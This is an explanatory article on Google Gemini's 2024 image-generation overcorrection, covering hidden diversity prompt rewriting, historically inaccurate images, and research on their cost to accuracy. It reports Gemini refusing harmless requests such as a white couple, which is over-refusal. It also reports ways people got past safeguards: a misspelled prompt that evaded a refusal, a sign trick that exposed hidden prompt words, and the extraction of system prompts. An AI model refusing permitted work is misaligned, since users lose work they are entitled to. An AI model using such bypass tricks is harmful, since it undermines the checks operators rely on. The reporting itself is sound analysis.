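# Overcorrection in bias mitigation: the 2024 Google Gemini image generation controversy

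## What Gemini produced and how Google responded

In February 2024, Google's chatbot, Gemini, generated images of Nazi-era German soldiers, American Founding Fathers and popes as people of several races, and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Users posted the results on X (formerly Twitter), and within days Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Google said it had adjusted Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range would be wrong. This was an overcorrection, a fix for one bias that produces errors in the opposite direction. Google restored the feature six months later, at first only for paying customers.

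### The bias Google set out to correct

An image generator is a model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It learns which visual features tend to go with which words by training on huge collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. A prompt like "a teacher" does not specify race or gender, but a picture of a teacher has to show them, so the model fills them in from patterns in its training data. The model's default is the kind of person it draws when the prompt does not specify one.

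An image generator's defaults reflect the imbalances in its training data. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes the usual training sets as mainly English-language and often containing stereotypes, and The Washington Post notes that they come mostly from the United States and Europe. When the Post asked Stable Diffusion XL, a freely available image generator, for images of people receiving social services, the model produced only non-white people, most of them dark-skinned. The images matched a stereotype rather than the real majority, since 63 percent of food stamp recipients in US Census Bureau survey data were white and 27 percent were Black.

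Google had its own reasons to worry about this. According to The New York Times, its Photos app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas in 2015, and the company then spent years building teams to catch offensive output and adding more varied pictures of doctors and businesspeople to its image search. When Google researchers described their first Imagen image generator in 2022, they warned of "social and cultural exclusion and bias", and Google held back a public demo partly for that reason, according to the Associated Press.

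### The pictures

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024, the date of its regional announcement, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024), and renamed the chatbot Gemini later that month. According to the main announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, the feature used a newer model, Imagen 2, and was available free in English in most countries. The announcement listed safeguards including limits on violent, offensive and sexually explicit content, a filter against pictures of named people, and a digital watermark. It did not mention any adjustment to the race or gender of the people in the pictures.

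Complaints grew rapidly in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist", and posted results for prompts such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" that seemed to show almost only women of colour. Other users then tried historical prompts.

The pictures of German soldiers appeared in a post of 20 February, which *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) later reproduced. The user who generated them told The New York Times that Gemini had at first refused to draw a German soldier in 1943. When the user tried again with a misspelling, "a 1943 German Solidier", Gemini produced several people of colour in German uniform. The misspelling seems to have bypassed whatever check had blocked the first request, after which Gemini handled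 the prompt like any other request for a person.

A day later, the account End Wokeness posted the most widely shared set of images, which Reason's *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus* (2024) reprinted. Asked for a portrait of "a Founding Father of America", Gemini produced a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. It produced a non-white man and a Black woman when asked for a Viking, and an Indian woman and a Black man when asked for a pope. Elon Musk, who owns X, and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread the posts and accused Google of political bias. On 22 February, the New York Post put one of the pictures on its front page.

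Some of these pictures were more wrong than others. The female pope is plainly an error, because the Catholic Church bars women from the papacy. A Black pope is easier to defend, since "a pope" need not mean a past pope, and The Washington Post pointed out that several cardinals then considered contenders were Black men from African countries. There is also archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, but they were a small minority, so a set of pictures with no typical Viking is misleading even if each picture is barely possible. No such defence applies to the pictures of the Founding Fathers, who were particular people whose appearance we know.

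Users also complained about refusals. The New York Times reported that Gemini produced images of Chinese and Black couples on request but refused requests for a white couple. The explanation in screenshots was that Gemini could not draw people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", so as not to perpetuate stereotypes, although that would have ruled out the Chinese and Black couples as well.

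### How common the fault was

Nobody outside Google could tell how often this happened, and Google gave no figure. Users on X posted the failures that struck them, so their posts cannot be used to estimate a rate. AP could not independently verify which prompts produced the best-known images.

Reporters who tried Gemini themselves got mixed results. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for a teacher, an engineer, an influencer, a gay couple, a handsome man and a beautiful woman, and Gemini produced white people for these prompts. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Gemini would not draw white people. It is also a little odd because Google later said it wanted a range of people for open-ended prompts like these.

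*Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, by Robertson in The Verge, gives the fullest set of tests of the disputed prompts, run on 21 February. "The Founding Fathers" now produced group portraits of almost exclusively white men, and "An American woman" produced a set with two women who looked white. On a desktop computer, Gemini refused to draw German soldiers of the Nazi period or an American president from the 1800s. On the mobile app, however, a colleague of Robertson's got three versions of a 1943 German soldier, who appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson was also able to generate images of Vikings, though another reporter was not.

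The clearest failure in these tests was new. When asked for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini returned what it called diverse results, some of which seemed to show Black and Native American women. The Senate had no female member until 1922, when a white woman served. Robertson objected that the picture erases a real history of race and gender discrimination, a different complaint from that of most critics on X.

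Some of this inconsistency may come from chance, since an image generator gives a different picture each time. Some may also come from repairs, since the technology site VentureBeat reported that users noticed Google correcting results during the controversy. If so, reporters were testing a product that had already been partly changed, and the original fault could have been more frequent than their results suggest. Reporters could reproduce the fault on some historical prompts, but their results aren't enough to estimate how often it occurred.

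### Google's explanation

Google first responded on 21 February. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product who led work on Gemini, acknowledged on X that Gemini was "offering inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised an immediate fix. Krawczyk wrote that Google designed its image generation to reflect its users around the world and would continue to do so for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog. Historical contexts "have more nuance to them", Krawczyk added, and Google would tune its image generation further to accommodate that. In a statement the same day, Google said that showing a wide range of people was generally a good thing, but that here it was "missing the mark".

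Google's patches soon proved insufficient, and on the morning of Thursday 22 February it announced that it would "pause the image generation of people" and release an improved version soon. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduced the statement. From then on, users who asked for an image of a person got a notice that Google was working on the feature.

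The fullest official account followed on 23 February. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote as the senior vice president in charge of Google's search engine and other businesses. Raghavan first set out what Gemini should have done. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want a range of people. Someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get just that, and someone who asks for people in a particular cultural or historical context should get an accurate picture of them. Gemini had departed from this in two ways:

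- Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini treated a request with a historical answer as if it were open-ended.
- Over time the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some prompts entirely, "wrongly interpreting some very anodyne prompts as sensitive". This is over-refusal, declining a harmless request because the system mistakes it for a sensitive one.

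Raghavan wrote that the first fault made Gemini overcompensate and the second made it over-conservative, and that Google had intended neither. He directly denied in the post that Google wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group. A day earlier, in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Casey Newton had guessed that the refusals were a bug rather than a policy and hoped Google would confirm it.

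AP rightly called the explanation partial. Raghavan never said how Google had done the tuning, which could mean further training of the model or rules applied to each request after training. Newton took it to mean prompt rewriting, in which a language model or a rule changes the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator, but Raghavan didn't confirm or deny this in his post. He also didn't discuss any of the viral pictures or name any prompt that Gemini had wrongly refused.

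Raghavan's explanation of the second fault is weaker than his explanation of the first. If the model had simply grown too cautious about race, it should also have refused to draw Chinese and Black couples, but in the reported cases it drew them. "Over time" is also vague for a feature that had been public for three weeks, and Raghavan did not say whether the caution had grown before or after the launch. On the day of his post, AP tested what Gemini would refuse, and it declined to make images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square, in one instance citing misinformation and the "trivialization of sensitive topics". Google had already switched off pictures of people by then, so these tests are weak evidence about the earlier refusals, though VentureBeat had reported that Gemini, before the pause, refused to show the man at Tiananmen Square.

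Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature's return but wrote that Gemini might still occasionally produce embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results. Raghavan recommended Google Search for reliable information on current events. Sourojit Ghosh, who studies bias in image generators at the University of Washington, found this disappointing and told AP that accurate or inoffensive results "should be a fairly low bar" for a company with Google's data.

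### From the pause to the return

On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI research division, DeepMind, told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that Google had applied a "well-intended feature" too bluntly, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024) reported that he expected Gemini's ability to generate images of people to return within the "next couple of weeks".

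That day, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.5 percent to $138.75, a loss of about $70 billion in market value according to Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response*. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* cites Dow Jones data for a slightly longer period, from the pause to just after Hassabis's promise, when Alphabet's market value fell 5.4 percent, from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion, or $96.9 billion. The S&P 500 lost 0.3 percent over the same period, so the fall was specific to Alphabet. Press reports attributed it to Gemini, but share prices alone can't show how much of it was due to the pictures and how much to wider doubts about Google's AI products.

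Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent staff a memo on 27 February, which Albergotti (2024) published in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Pichai went further than Raghavan by conceding that Gemini's responses had "shown bias". His apology covered written answers as well as pictures, because users had by then found Gemini equating Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process, "robust evals and red-teaming" (systematic tests, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and technical recommendations, but gave no details.

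Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google and had returned to work on AI, was blunter in a video recorded at AGI House in San Francisco. "We definitely messed up on the image generation", Brin said, and blamed it mostly on "not thorough testing". This is consistent with Raghavan's account. The tuning caused the fault, and thin testing let it reach the public. Brin also said that Gemini should by then be "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 4 March. Brin did not say what the test cases were or what counted as better, so the figure is hard to use.

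The fix took six months instead of a couple of weeks. Quartz, citing interviews in Wired, reported that Sissie Hsiao, who ran the Gemini app, gave the team time to fix the image generator before releasing it again. In the meantime, on 25 July, Google published a set of principles and policies for Gemini. The pictures were probably not the only reason, since Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) connected the documents with a later embarrassment, in which Google's AI summaries had advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza.

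The principles in Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* still apply to the February faults. The page's three headings say that Gemini should follow the user's directions, adapt to their needs and safeguard their experience. The page also says that Gemini should not make assumptions about a user's intent, and that Google aims to reduce over time the number of prompts Gemini leaves unanswered. A request for a white couple is easy to handle under these rules. A request for a 1943 German soldier is harder because the user hasn't specified a race, so Gemini has to infer it from the date, and the page has no rule for doing that.

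On 28 August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would again generate images of people, and introduced a new image generator, Imagen 3 (reported the same day in Android Authority's *Everyone can now try Google's most advanced image generator*, 2024). According to Google's *New in Gemini*, only subscribers to the paid versions (Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise) would be able to generate images of people, as an early-access feature starting in English. Gemini would not make photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, images of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles, but did not explain how Gemini now distinguished open-ended prompts from historical ones.

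In October, Imagen 3 was free for other subjects, but generating images of people still required Gemini Advanced, which cost $19.99 a month after a free trial, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Free users later began to get this feature, as 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported.

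## How hidden diversity instructions work and why they failed

Raghavan blamed the historical errors on Google's tuning but did not say which part of the product Google had tuned. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes ChatGPT's image generator in more detail. It is the best available guide to where a correction for bias can enter such a system.

### From the prompt to the picture

When a user types a prompt into the chatbot, the chatbot's language model may refuse it. The system also checks the prompt against lists of blocked words and with classifiers, which are programs that sort text or pictures into categories such as allowed and forbidden. If the prompt passes, the language model rewrites it and sends the new version to the image generator, which never receives the user's original wording. Another classifier then checks the finished pictures and blocks any that break the rules.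 A product that generates more pictures than it displays also needs a way to choose which ones to show.

Most prompt rewriting adds detail that has nothing to do with race, because image generators do better with detail and short prompts leave nearly everything open. When Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked DALL-E 3 to "generate a banana" for *Rendering misrepresentation*, a Brookings Institution commentary, ChatGPT turned the prompt into a description of a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background.

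A company can make an image generator show more varied people in several ways. It can rebalance the training pictures, or train the finished model further using people's ratings of its output. The Washington Post notes that both are more expensive and laborious than adding a rule on top of a finished model. One such rule is a diversity instruction, which is text the system adds to a prompt, usually without showing the user, to ask for people of varied race or gender. For example, "a group of pedestrians" might become "a diverse group of pedestrians". The company can also leave the prompt unchanged and favour some of the finished pictures over others.

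### How users caught DALL-E 2 adding words

The best-documented diversity instruction dates from July 2022, when OpenAI announced a technique for DALL-E 2, its image generator at the time. The technique applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique.

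That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the rates behind it. A twelvefold increase could be from 1 percent to 12 percent or from 8 percent to 96 percent. The figure also doesn't measure accuracy, since a racially mixed set of medieval English kings would count as an improvement.

OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users found out almost immediately. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that on the day of the announcement, a Twitter user named Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK".

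The trick works if the system adds its extra words to the end of the prompt. The image generator then receives something like "a person holding a sign that says black" and draws the last word on the sign. The word is unlikely to appear by chance. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated pictures rarely contain coherent text that isn't in the prompt.

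An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person, the system specified a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". Offert and Phan objected that this "did not fix the model but the user". That seems right as a technical description, because DALL-E 2 still had the same defaults, which would return whenever the system didn't add words for race and gender.

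### What outsiders inferred about Gemini

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team who was chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face in 2024, suggested two possible mechanisms to The Washington Post. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". It might have chosen the terms at random, and might have added several at once. Or Google might have been ranking the finished pictures by skin tone. If Gemini generated ten pictures and displayed four, it could have shown those with darker-skinned people first. Both suggestions are inferences from the pictures, and Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

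Terms added to the prompt explain the pictures better than ranking does. Ranking can only promote images the generator has already produced, and ten ordinary attempts at a 1943 German soldier would probably include few Black men or Asian women, if any. The Founding Father in a Native American headdress is also easier to explain if the words "Native American" were in the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that the correction lay outside the image generator. In Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*, a reporter asked ImageFX, a separate Google tool also built on Imagen 2, for images of people from medieval England and got historically plausible results. This is only one person's test, and it doesn't show whether Gemini was rewriting prompts or ranking images, since it could have done either without any change to Imagen 2.

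Users also tried to get Gemini to reveal the instruction. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that someone on X claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the system, and that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before the prompt reached the image generator. According to *Just when you think the Google Gemini AI story can't get any*, from the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, Gemini told a user who had asked for a leprechaun that it added words like "diverse" or "inclusive", or the names of ethnicities and genders.

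These extracts are weak evidence on their own. A chatbot can produce a plausible account of its own workings without access to them, and OpenAI's method had been public for a year and a half. Ars Technica found the description consistent with how such systems work, but a good guess would be too. Some users reported that the sign trick also worked on Gemini, producing a medieval English king holding a sign that said "black african". That would be stronger evidence, because the words would have come from the rewritten prompt rather than from Gemini's description of it, but the report is second-hand.

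Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, which is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, gives the most detailed account, based on anonymous Google employees. In this account, Gemini passed each picture request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite requests. Google had trained this smaller model on examples that another language model wrote using a diversity "preamble" several pages long. "Show me an auto mechanic" would become a list of mechanics of different ethnicities, and the image model would check the list against safety rules, draw the pictures and check them again. Google has not confirmed any of this. If it is accurate, the chatbot that users questioned was not the model that rewrote their requests, so its answers about the rewriting may have been guesses.

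The closest thing to official confirmation that Gemini rewrote prompts is Platformer's advertisement for a podcast interview with Hassabis, which said the interview covered "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity". That wording is Platformer's own. Prompt rewriting is by far the most likely mechanism, but the exact instruction remains unconfirmed.

### The missing check

Suppose such an instruction adds "white", "Black", "Asian" or "Native American" to the prompt for each picture, choosing at random with equal probability. A user asks for "a 1943 German soldier" and gets four pictures. Each has a 75 percent chance of showing a soldier who isn't white, so the chance that none of the four soldiers is white is about 32 percent (0.75⁴). The chance that all four are white is 1 in 256 (0.25⁴). If the instruction chose "white" only one time in ten, 66 percent of sets would have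 no white soldier.

The same rule works as intended for "a teacher", where any of the four terms gives a reasonable picture. OpenAI's 2022 condition would treat "a teacher" and "a 1943 German soldier" the same way, because neither prompt specifies a race. But the second prompt implies one, and a rule that looks only for explicit mentions of race will miss this. The rule lacks context-sensitive mitigation, a correction for bias that first checks whether the request leaves race or gender open.

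Ars Technica suggested that Google could tell its system not to insert diversity when a prompt involves a historical subject. That would fix the images of the soldiers and the Founding Fathers, but context also matters in prompts that aren't historical. Baum and Villasenor, for example, say that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect the people who typically live in each city.

Gemini seems to have taken context into account sometimes. Brussels Signal (2024) reported that requests for Zulu warriors, samurai and a mariachi band produced people of a single culture. Even a crude rule might count "Zulu" as a stated ethnicity, but "samurai" and "mariachi band" don't name a people. Critics took such results as a sign that the correction worked in only one direction. The results fit that reading, but a few prompts aren't enough to establish it.

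OpenAI scored versions of its prompt-rewriting system for DALL-E 3 on how well they matched the behaviour it wanted, using a scale that is meaningful only for comparison. The original instructions scored 60.8 and improved instructions scored 64.0. When a second language model went over the rewritten prompt, the score rose to between 75 and 77. OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with the 64.0 version, without the second check, citing trade-offs that included speed. It also admitted that early versions had added too much to prompts, sometimes putting people into scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human.

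### When the instruction does too little

OpenAI's system shows that the same kind of fix can fail in the opposite direction. An early trial of DALL-E 3 produced images of people who were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to write more diverse descriptions of people. Baum and Villasenor tested the tuned system in March and April 2024.

When asked for "a group of rich people", ChatGPT rewrote the prompt to begin with "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some diversity of skin tone. When asked for "rich people", it did not mention diversity in the rewritten prompt, and a set of ten pictures showed little diversity. The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the diversity instruction, although they have no bearing on whether the people should be diverse.

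For the prompt "a successful person", all 20 pictures appeared to show a young white man. The rewritten prompts described tailored suits and city offices but did not mention ethnicity, gender or age, so the image generator filled those in from its defaults. Offert and Phan had identified the same weakness in DALL-E 2.

A clear instruction doesn't guarantee the result. *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Dylan Patel of the publication SemiAnalysis tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot. The prompt included the instruction to "use all different descents with equal probability". Yet when Albergotti asked for a group of orthopedic surgeons, he got five white men, and when he asked for people golfing and a pickleball meetup, he got only white people. The instruction seemed to work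 better for gender, since pictures of bankers and racing drivers included at least one woman.

### The same errors at Meta and Adobe

Meta's image generator, Imagine, made the same kind of mistakes as Gemini. Axios tested it in Instagram and Facebook messages about a week after Google's pause and reported the results in *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024). A request for a group of popes produced Black popes, and many pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. "A group of people in American colonial times" produced Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms. The football result shows that Imagine could also miss the context of a prompt that wasn't historical.

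Adobe's image generator, Firefly, is a more informative case because Adobe trained it on very different data (stock pictures, openly licensed pictures and public domain works). In *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) reports getting pictures from Firefly of Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events" and conceded that these pictures were off base.

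Firefly also had trouble with explicit requests. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, Adobe based its default on the ethnicities common in the user's region, and any ethnicity in the prompt was supposed to override that default. But when Albergotti asked for a comic book character who was an old white man, Firefly produced one and added a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. An Adobe customer had complained of nearly the same problem in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini controversy.

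The Meta and Adobe cases are evidence against blaming the failure entirely on Google's politics. Albergotti points out that Adobe has never been a centre of employee activism as Google has. We can't tell from these cases whether Google's correction was stronger than its competitors', because nobody ran the same prompts through all the products often enough to compare them.

### Why Gemini refused some requests

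Over-refusal is a separate fault, because a system can decline a prompt without rewriting it. Gemini drew Chinese, Jewish, Black and South African couples when users asked for a "glamour shot" but would not draw a white couple, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Brussels Signal reported that Gemini
 returned pictures for "strong black man" and an error message for "strong white man". Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reported that Fox News Digital asked several times for a picture of a white person and got a similar refusal each time.

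Not everyone saw this pattern. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* could not replicate users' complaints and noted that some journalists had reported refusals for both Black and white people. The failure to replicate means little because the one test the article describes took place on the morning of the pause, when Gemini was already refusing to generate any images. The journalists' reports matter more because they suggest the filter was erratic as well as lopsided.

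Platformer attributed the refusals to the rewriting, but that doesn't fully explain why Gemini refused to draw a white couple. A language model might refuse because the request conflicts with an instruction to show a range of people, but a request for a Chinese couple conflicts with it just as much, and Gemini fulfilled that one.

A filter that learned from examples could explain the difference. Such a filter estimates a prompt's risk from its resemblance to prompts that people have labelled harmful, not from the user's intent. If "white people" appeared in those examples mostly in racist material, the phrase alone could cause the filter to block a harmless prompt, while "Chinese couple" would be allowed. This would fit Raghavan's remark that Gemini mistook anodyne prompts for sensitive ones, but Google has not said that this is what happened.

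The misspelled request for a "German Solidier" supports the idea that there were two separate faults, because it got past the refusal and then triggered the diversity correction. Engadget found that trying to correct one fault could also trigger the other. Gemini showed people of colour when asked for popes throughout the ages, and when the reporter asked it to make the pictures historically accurate, Gemini refused to produce any.

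Blocking words can also hide an error without correcting it. Axios reported that Meta's Imagine would not respond in Instagram to prompts containing "Nazi" or "slave". This prevented the most embarrassing images, but Imagine still depicted popes and colonists inaccurately.

### Why testing missed the fault

Surprisingly, Google launched the image generator with historical errors that a few minutes with the right prompts would have exposed. Wired's history of Gemini, published in March 2025, gives the fullest account of the testing. Its sources described a small number of reviewers who worked by trial and error and mainly feared that Gemini would produce racist pictures. Early prototypes had produced racial stereotypes, according to a summary in Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025).

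Fear of stereotyped images probably shaped what reviewers looked for. A reviewer worried about stereotypes will try prompts about doctors or criminals and count a varied set of people as a success. A stronger diversity instruction always looks better on these tests. They can't reveal when it goes too far, because they don't include prompts for which a varied set of people would be wrong.

Solana's anonymous sources claim that the team did know, and that people had warned it about "overdiversification" before launch. The claim is unconfirmed but compatible with Wired's account, since the team could have heard the warning and lacked the time to act on it. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, made a similar guess, telling Platformer that the people doing this work at Google "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available".

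According to Wired's sources, the reviewers asked for more time and urged Google to block all pictures of people. Google allowed such pictures at launch and blocked them three weeks later.

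## Competing fairness goals and the measured cost to accuracy

To judge whether a correction for bias has worked, a reviewer needs some idea of what the right picture would have been. People hold image generators to at least five different goals:

- Obey the user's words. A request for a white veterinarian should produce a white veterinarian.
- Match the historical record. A picture of the US constitutional convention of 1787 should show white men.
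- Match present-day proportions. Men should appear in pictures of nurses about as often as they work as nurses.
- Show groups equally. Half the nurses should be men, whatever the proportion in real hospitals.
- Treat requests about every group alike. A generator that draws a Chinese couple on request should also draw a white couple.

No generator can meet all of these goals for every prompt, because they sometimes require different pictures. For example, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites US labour data in which women held 31 percent of chief executive jobs in 2023. A generator that matches that figure exactly and chooses each person independently will show four men in 23 percent of sets of four (0.69⁴), and a user who sees one of those sets may well suspect bias. Equal showing requires two women in every set, but this generator will produce that result in only 27 percent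 of sets.

The conflict is sharper in jobs with fewer women. Women make up 11 percent of volunteer firefighters in Germany, according to *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025). A generator that matched this share would show only men in 63 percent of four-image sets, and a set with even one woman would overstate women's real share.

Matching proportions also requires choosing a population. OpenAI weighted its 2022 instruction by the world's population, while Adobe used the user's region. Gupta and Brown found that four versions of Stable Diffusion showed too few women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average, compared with US labour data. *BAFIS* (2026), another study of occupations, reports no such exaggeration relative to German labour statistics. Job titles can also be ambiguous. "Cleaner" covers US janitors, who are about 29 percent women,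 and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89 percent women. A set of pictures with equal numbers of men and women would show too many women for janitors and too few for housekeeping cleaners.

Researchers often skip this choice and assume that equal representation is right. Peinl reviewed papers on biased image generators and found that all of them made this assumption without questioning it. Equal representation also involves several goals that can conflict. *DebiasPI* (2025), which describes a way for users to set the proportions they want, reports that asking for a balance of races improved the balance of genders but made skin tones less varied.

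### When the record is uncertain

The historical record can leave room for dispute. The Washington Post defended some of Gemini's Vikings partly because Viking trade routes extended to Turkey and North Africa. Those routes make a non-white person in a Viking scene possible, but they don't establish how often a generator should draw one. The newspaper's point about African cardinals raises a different problem, because the prompt "a pope" doesn't specify whether the user wants a past pope or a possible future one.

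De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, met this problem on a large scale when they generated 30,000 images with three open models, using prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century". They could not establish a factual baseline for who did each activity in each period across the world, so they used estimates from the language model GPT-4o. These estimates are a rough guide at best, because they could be checked against historical statistics only for education, farming and work, and only by gender and continent, not race.

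Still, some of the mismatches were large enough to be informative. The model FLUX.1 drew too many men cooking and too many women in 17th- and 18th-century education. White people were generally too common, but pictures of farming and religion sometimes had too many non-white people. Some 18th-century music listeners wore headphones, which suggests that the models responded more to the activity than to the date. Nobody had added a diversity instruction to these prompts, so image generators make historical errors even without a correction for bias. A fair test therefore has to measure how many errors the correction adds.

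### The DoFaiR benchmark

Wan, Wu and colleagues ran such a test in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They reduced the uncertainty about the record by choosing specific events. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 fact-checked cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names an event, a type of participant, the groups that took part and the most common group. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled them with the help of Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct, so the benchmark contains some labelling errors.

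Wan and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the faces of the participants, first with no diversity instruction and then with each of two instructions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups). The other said that anyone could be a participant, regardless of race or gender. A classifier called FairFace then sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders. The researchers could not test Gemini because Google had paused its generation of images of people.

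Their measures capture demographic factuality, or how closely the race and gender of the people in a picture match those of the people who were really there. The most useful one is the share of groups the picture gets right, either by showing a group that was present or by leaving out one that was absent. Suppose only white men took part in an event, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian men. The picture is right about white people and the four groups it leaves out, but wrong about Black and East Asian people, so it scores 5/7.

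A picture of only Black men would also score 5/7, because it omits one group and wrongly adds another. Most people would call that a worse error. A second measure marks only the most common group. If white men are the largest group in the mixed picture, that picture scores 7/7, while the picture of only Black men still scores 5/7.

With either instruction, DALL-E 3's accuracy on which racial groups were present fell from 64.9 percent to about 56.5 percent. Its accuracy on the most common group fell less, from 77.4 to about 72 percent, so the instructions seem to have added absent groups more often than they replaced the main one. Stable Diffusion's accuracy on which groups were present fell by only 3 to 5 points. Averaged over the two instructions, DALL-E 3's pictures became more diverse in 54.7 percent of race cases and less factual in 63.8 percent of those. Both changes occurred together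 in about 35 percent of all race cases and 26 percent of all gender cases.

Even without added instructions, DALL-E 3's pictures showed about 1.3 more racial groups than had taken part, and the instructions raised this to between 2 and 2.2. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting might explain part of the initial error, but Stable Diffusion was about as inaccurate without any rewriting. Some of the apparent errors may also come from FairFace misclassifying faces.

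The paper's headline figure exaggerates the effect. Wan and colleagues report that the instructions increased the divergence from the real level of diversity by 181.66 percent on average. This matches the average of four increases for DALL-E 3, 50 and 63 percent for race and 309 and 305 percent for gender. The gender increases are large because the baseline was only 5.2 percent, so a rise to about 21 percent quadrupled it.

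One of those gender results is also doubtful. All four of DALL-E 3's scores for the "diverse gender groups" instruction are identical to Stable Diffusion's, which looks like a copying error. Without that result, the average increase is about 139 percent. The race results don't depend on it and are better evidence of the loss of accuracy.

### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues also tested a fix that keeps the diversity instruction but adds historical facts. The system searches Wikipedia for who took part in the event, and a language model turns the passages into guidance on race and gender for DALL-E 3. The researchers compared this with having the language model supply the facts without a search, and with prompting it to think step by step. The table shows how accurately DALL-E 3 depicted which racial groups were present. Without the diversity instruction, its accuracy was 64.9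 percent.

| Method | "From diverse racial groups" | "Irrespective of" race |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction alone | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| With facts from memory | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| With retrieved facts | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Only the retrieved facts raised accuracy above the baseline with both instructions. Step-by-step reasoning only brought it back near the baseline. Wan and colleagues found that the language model could correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event and then plan how to change that, because the diversity instruction still applied.

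The test favours retrieval somewhat, because the researchers used the same kind of Wikipedia search to write the answer key. Even with that advantage, DALL-E 3 got about three in ten groups wrong. All the cases are historical, so we can't tell whether a system with this fix would still show a range of people when asked for "a teacher".

### Difference awareness

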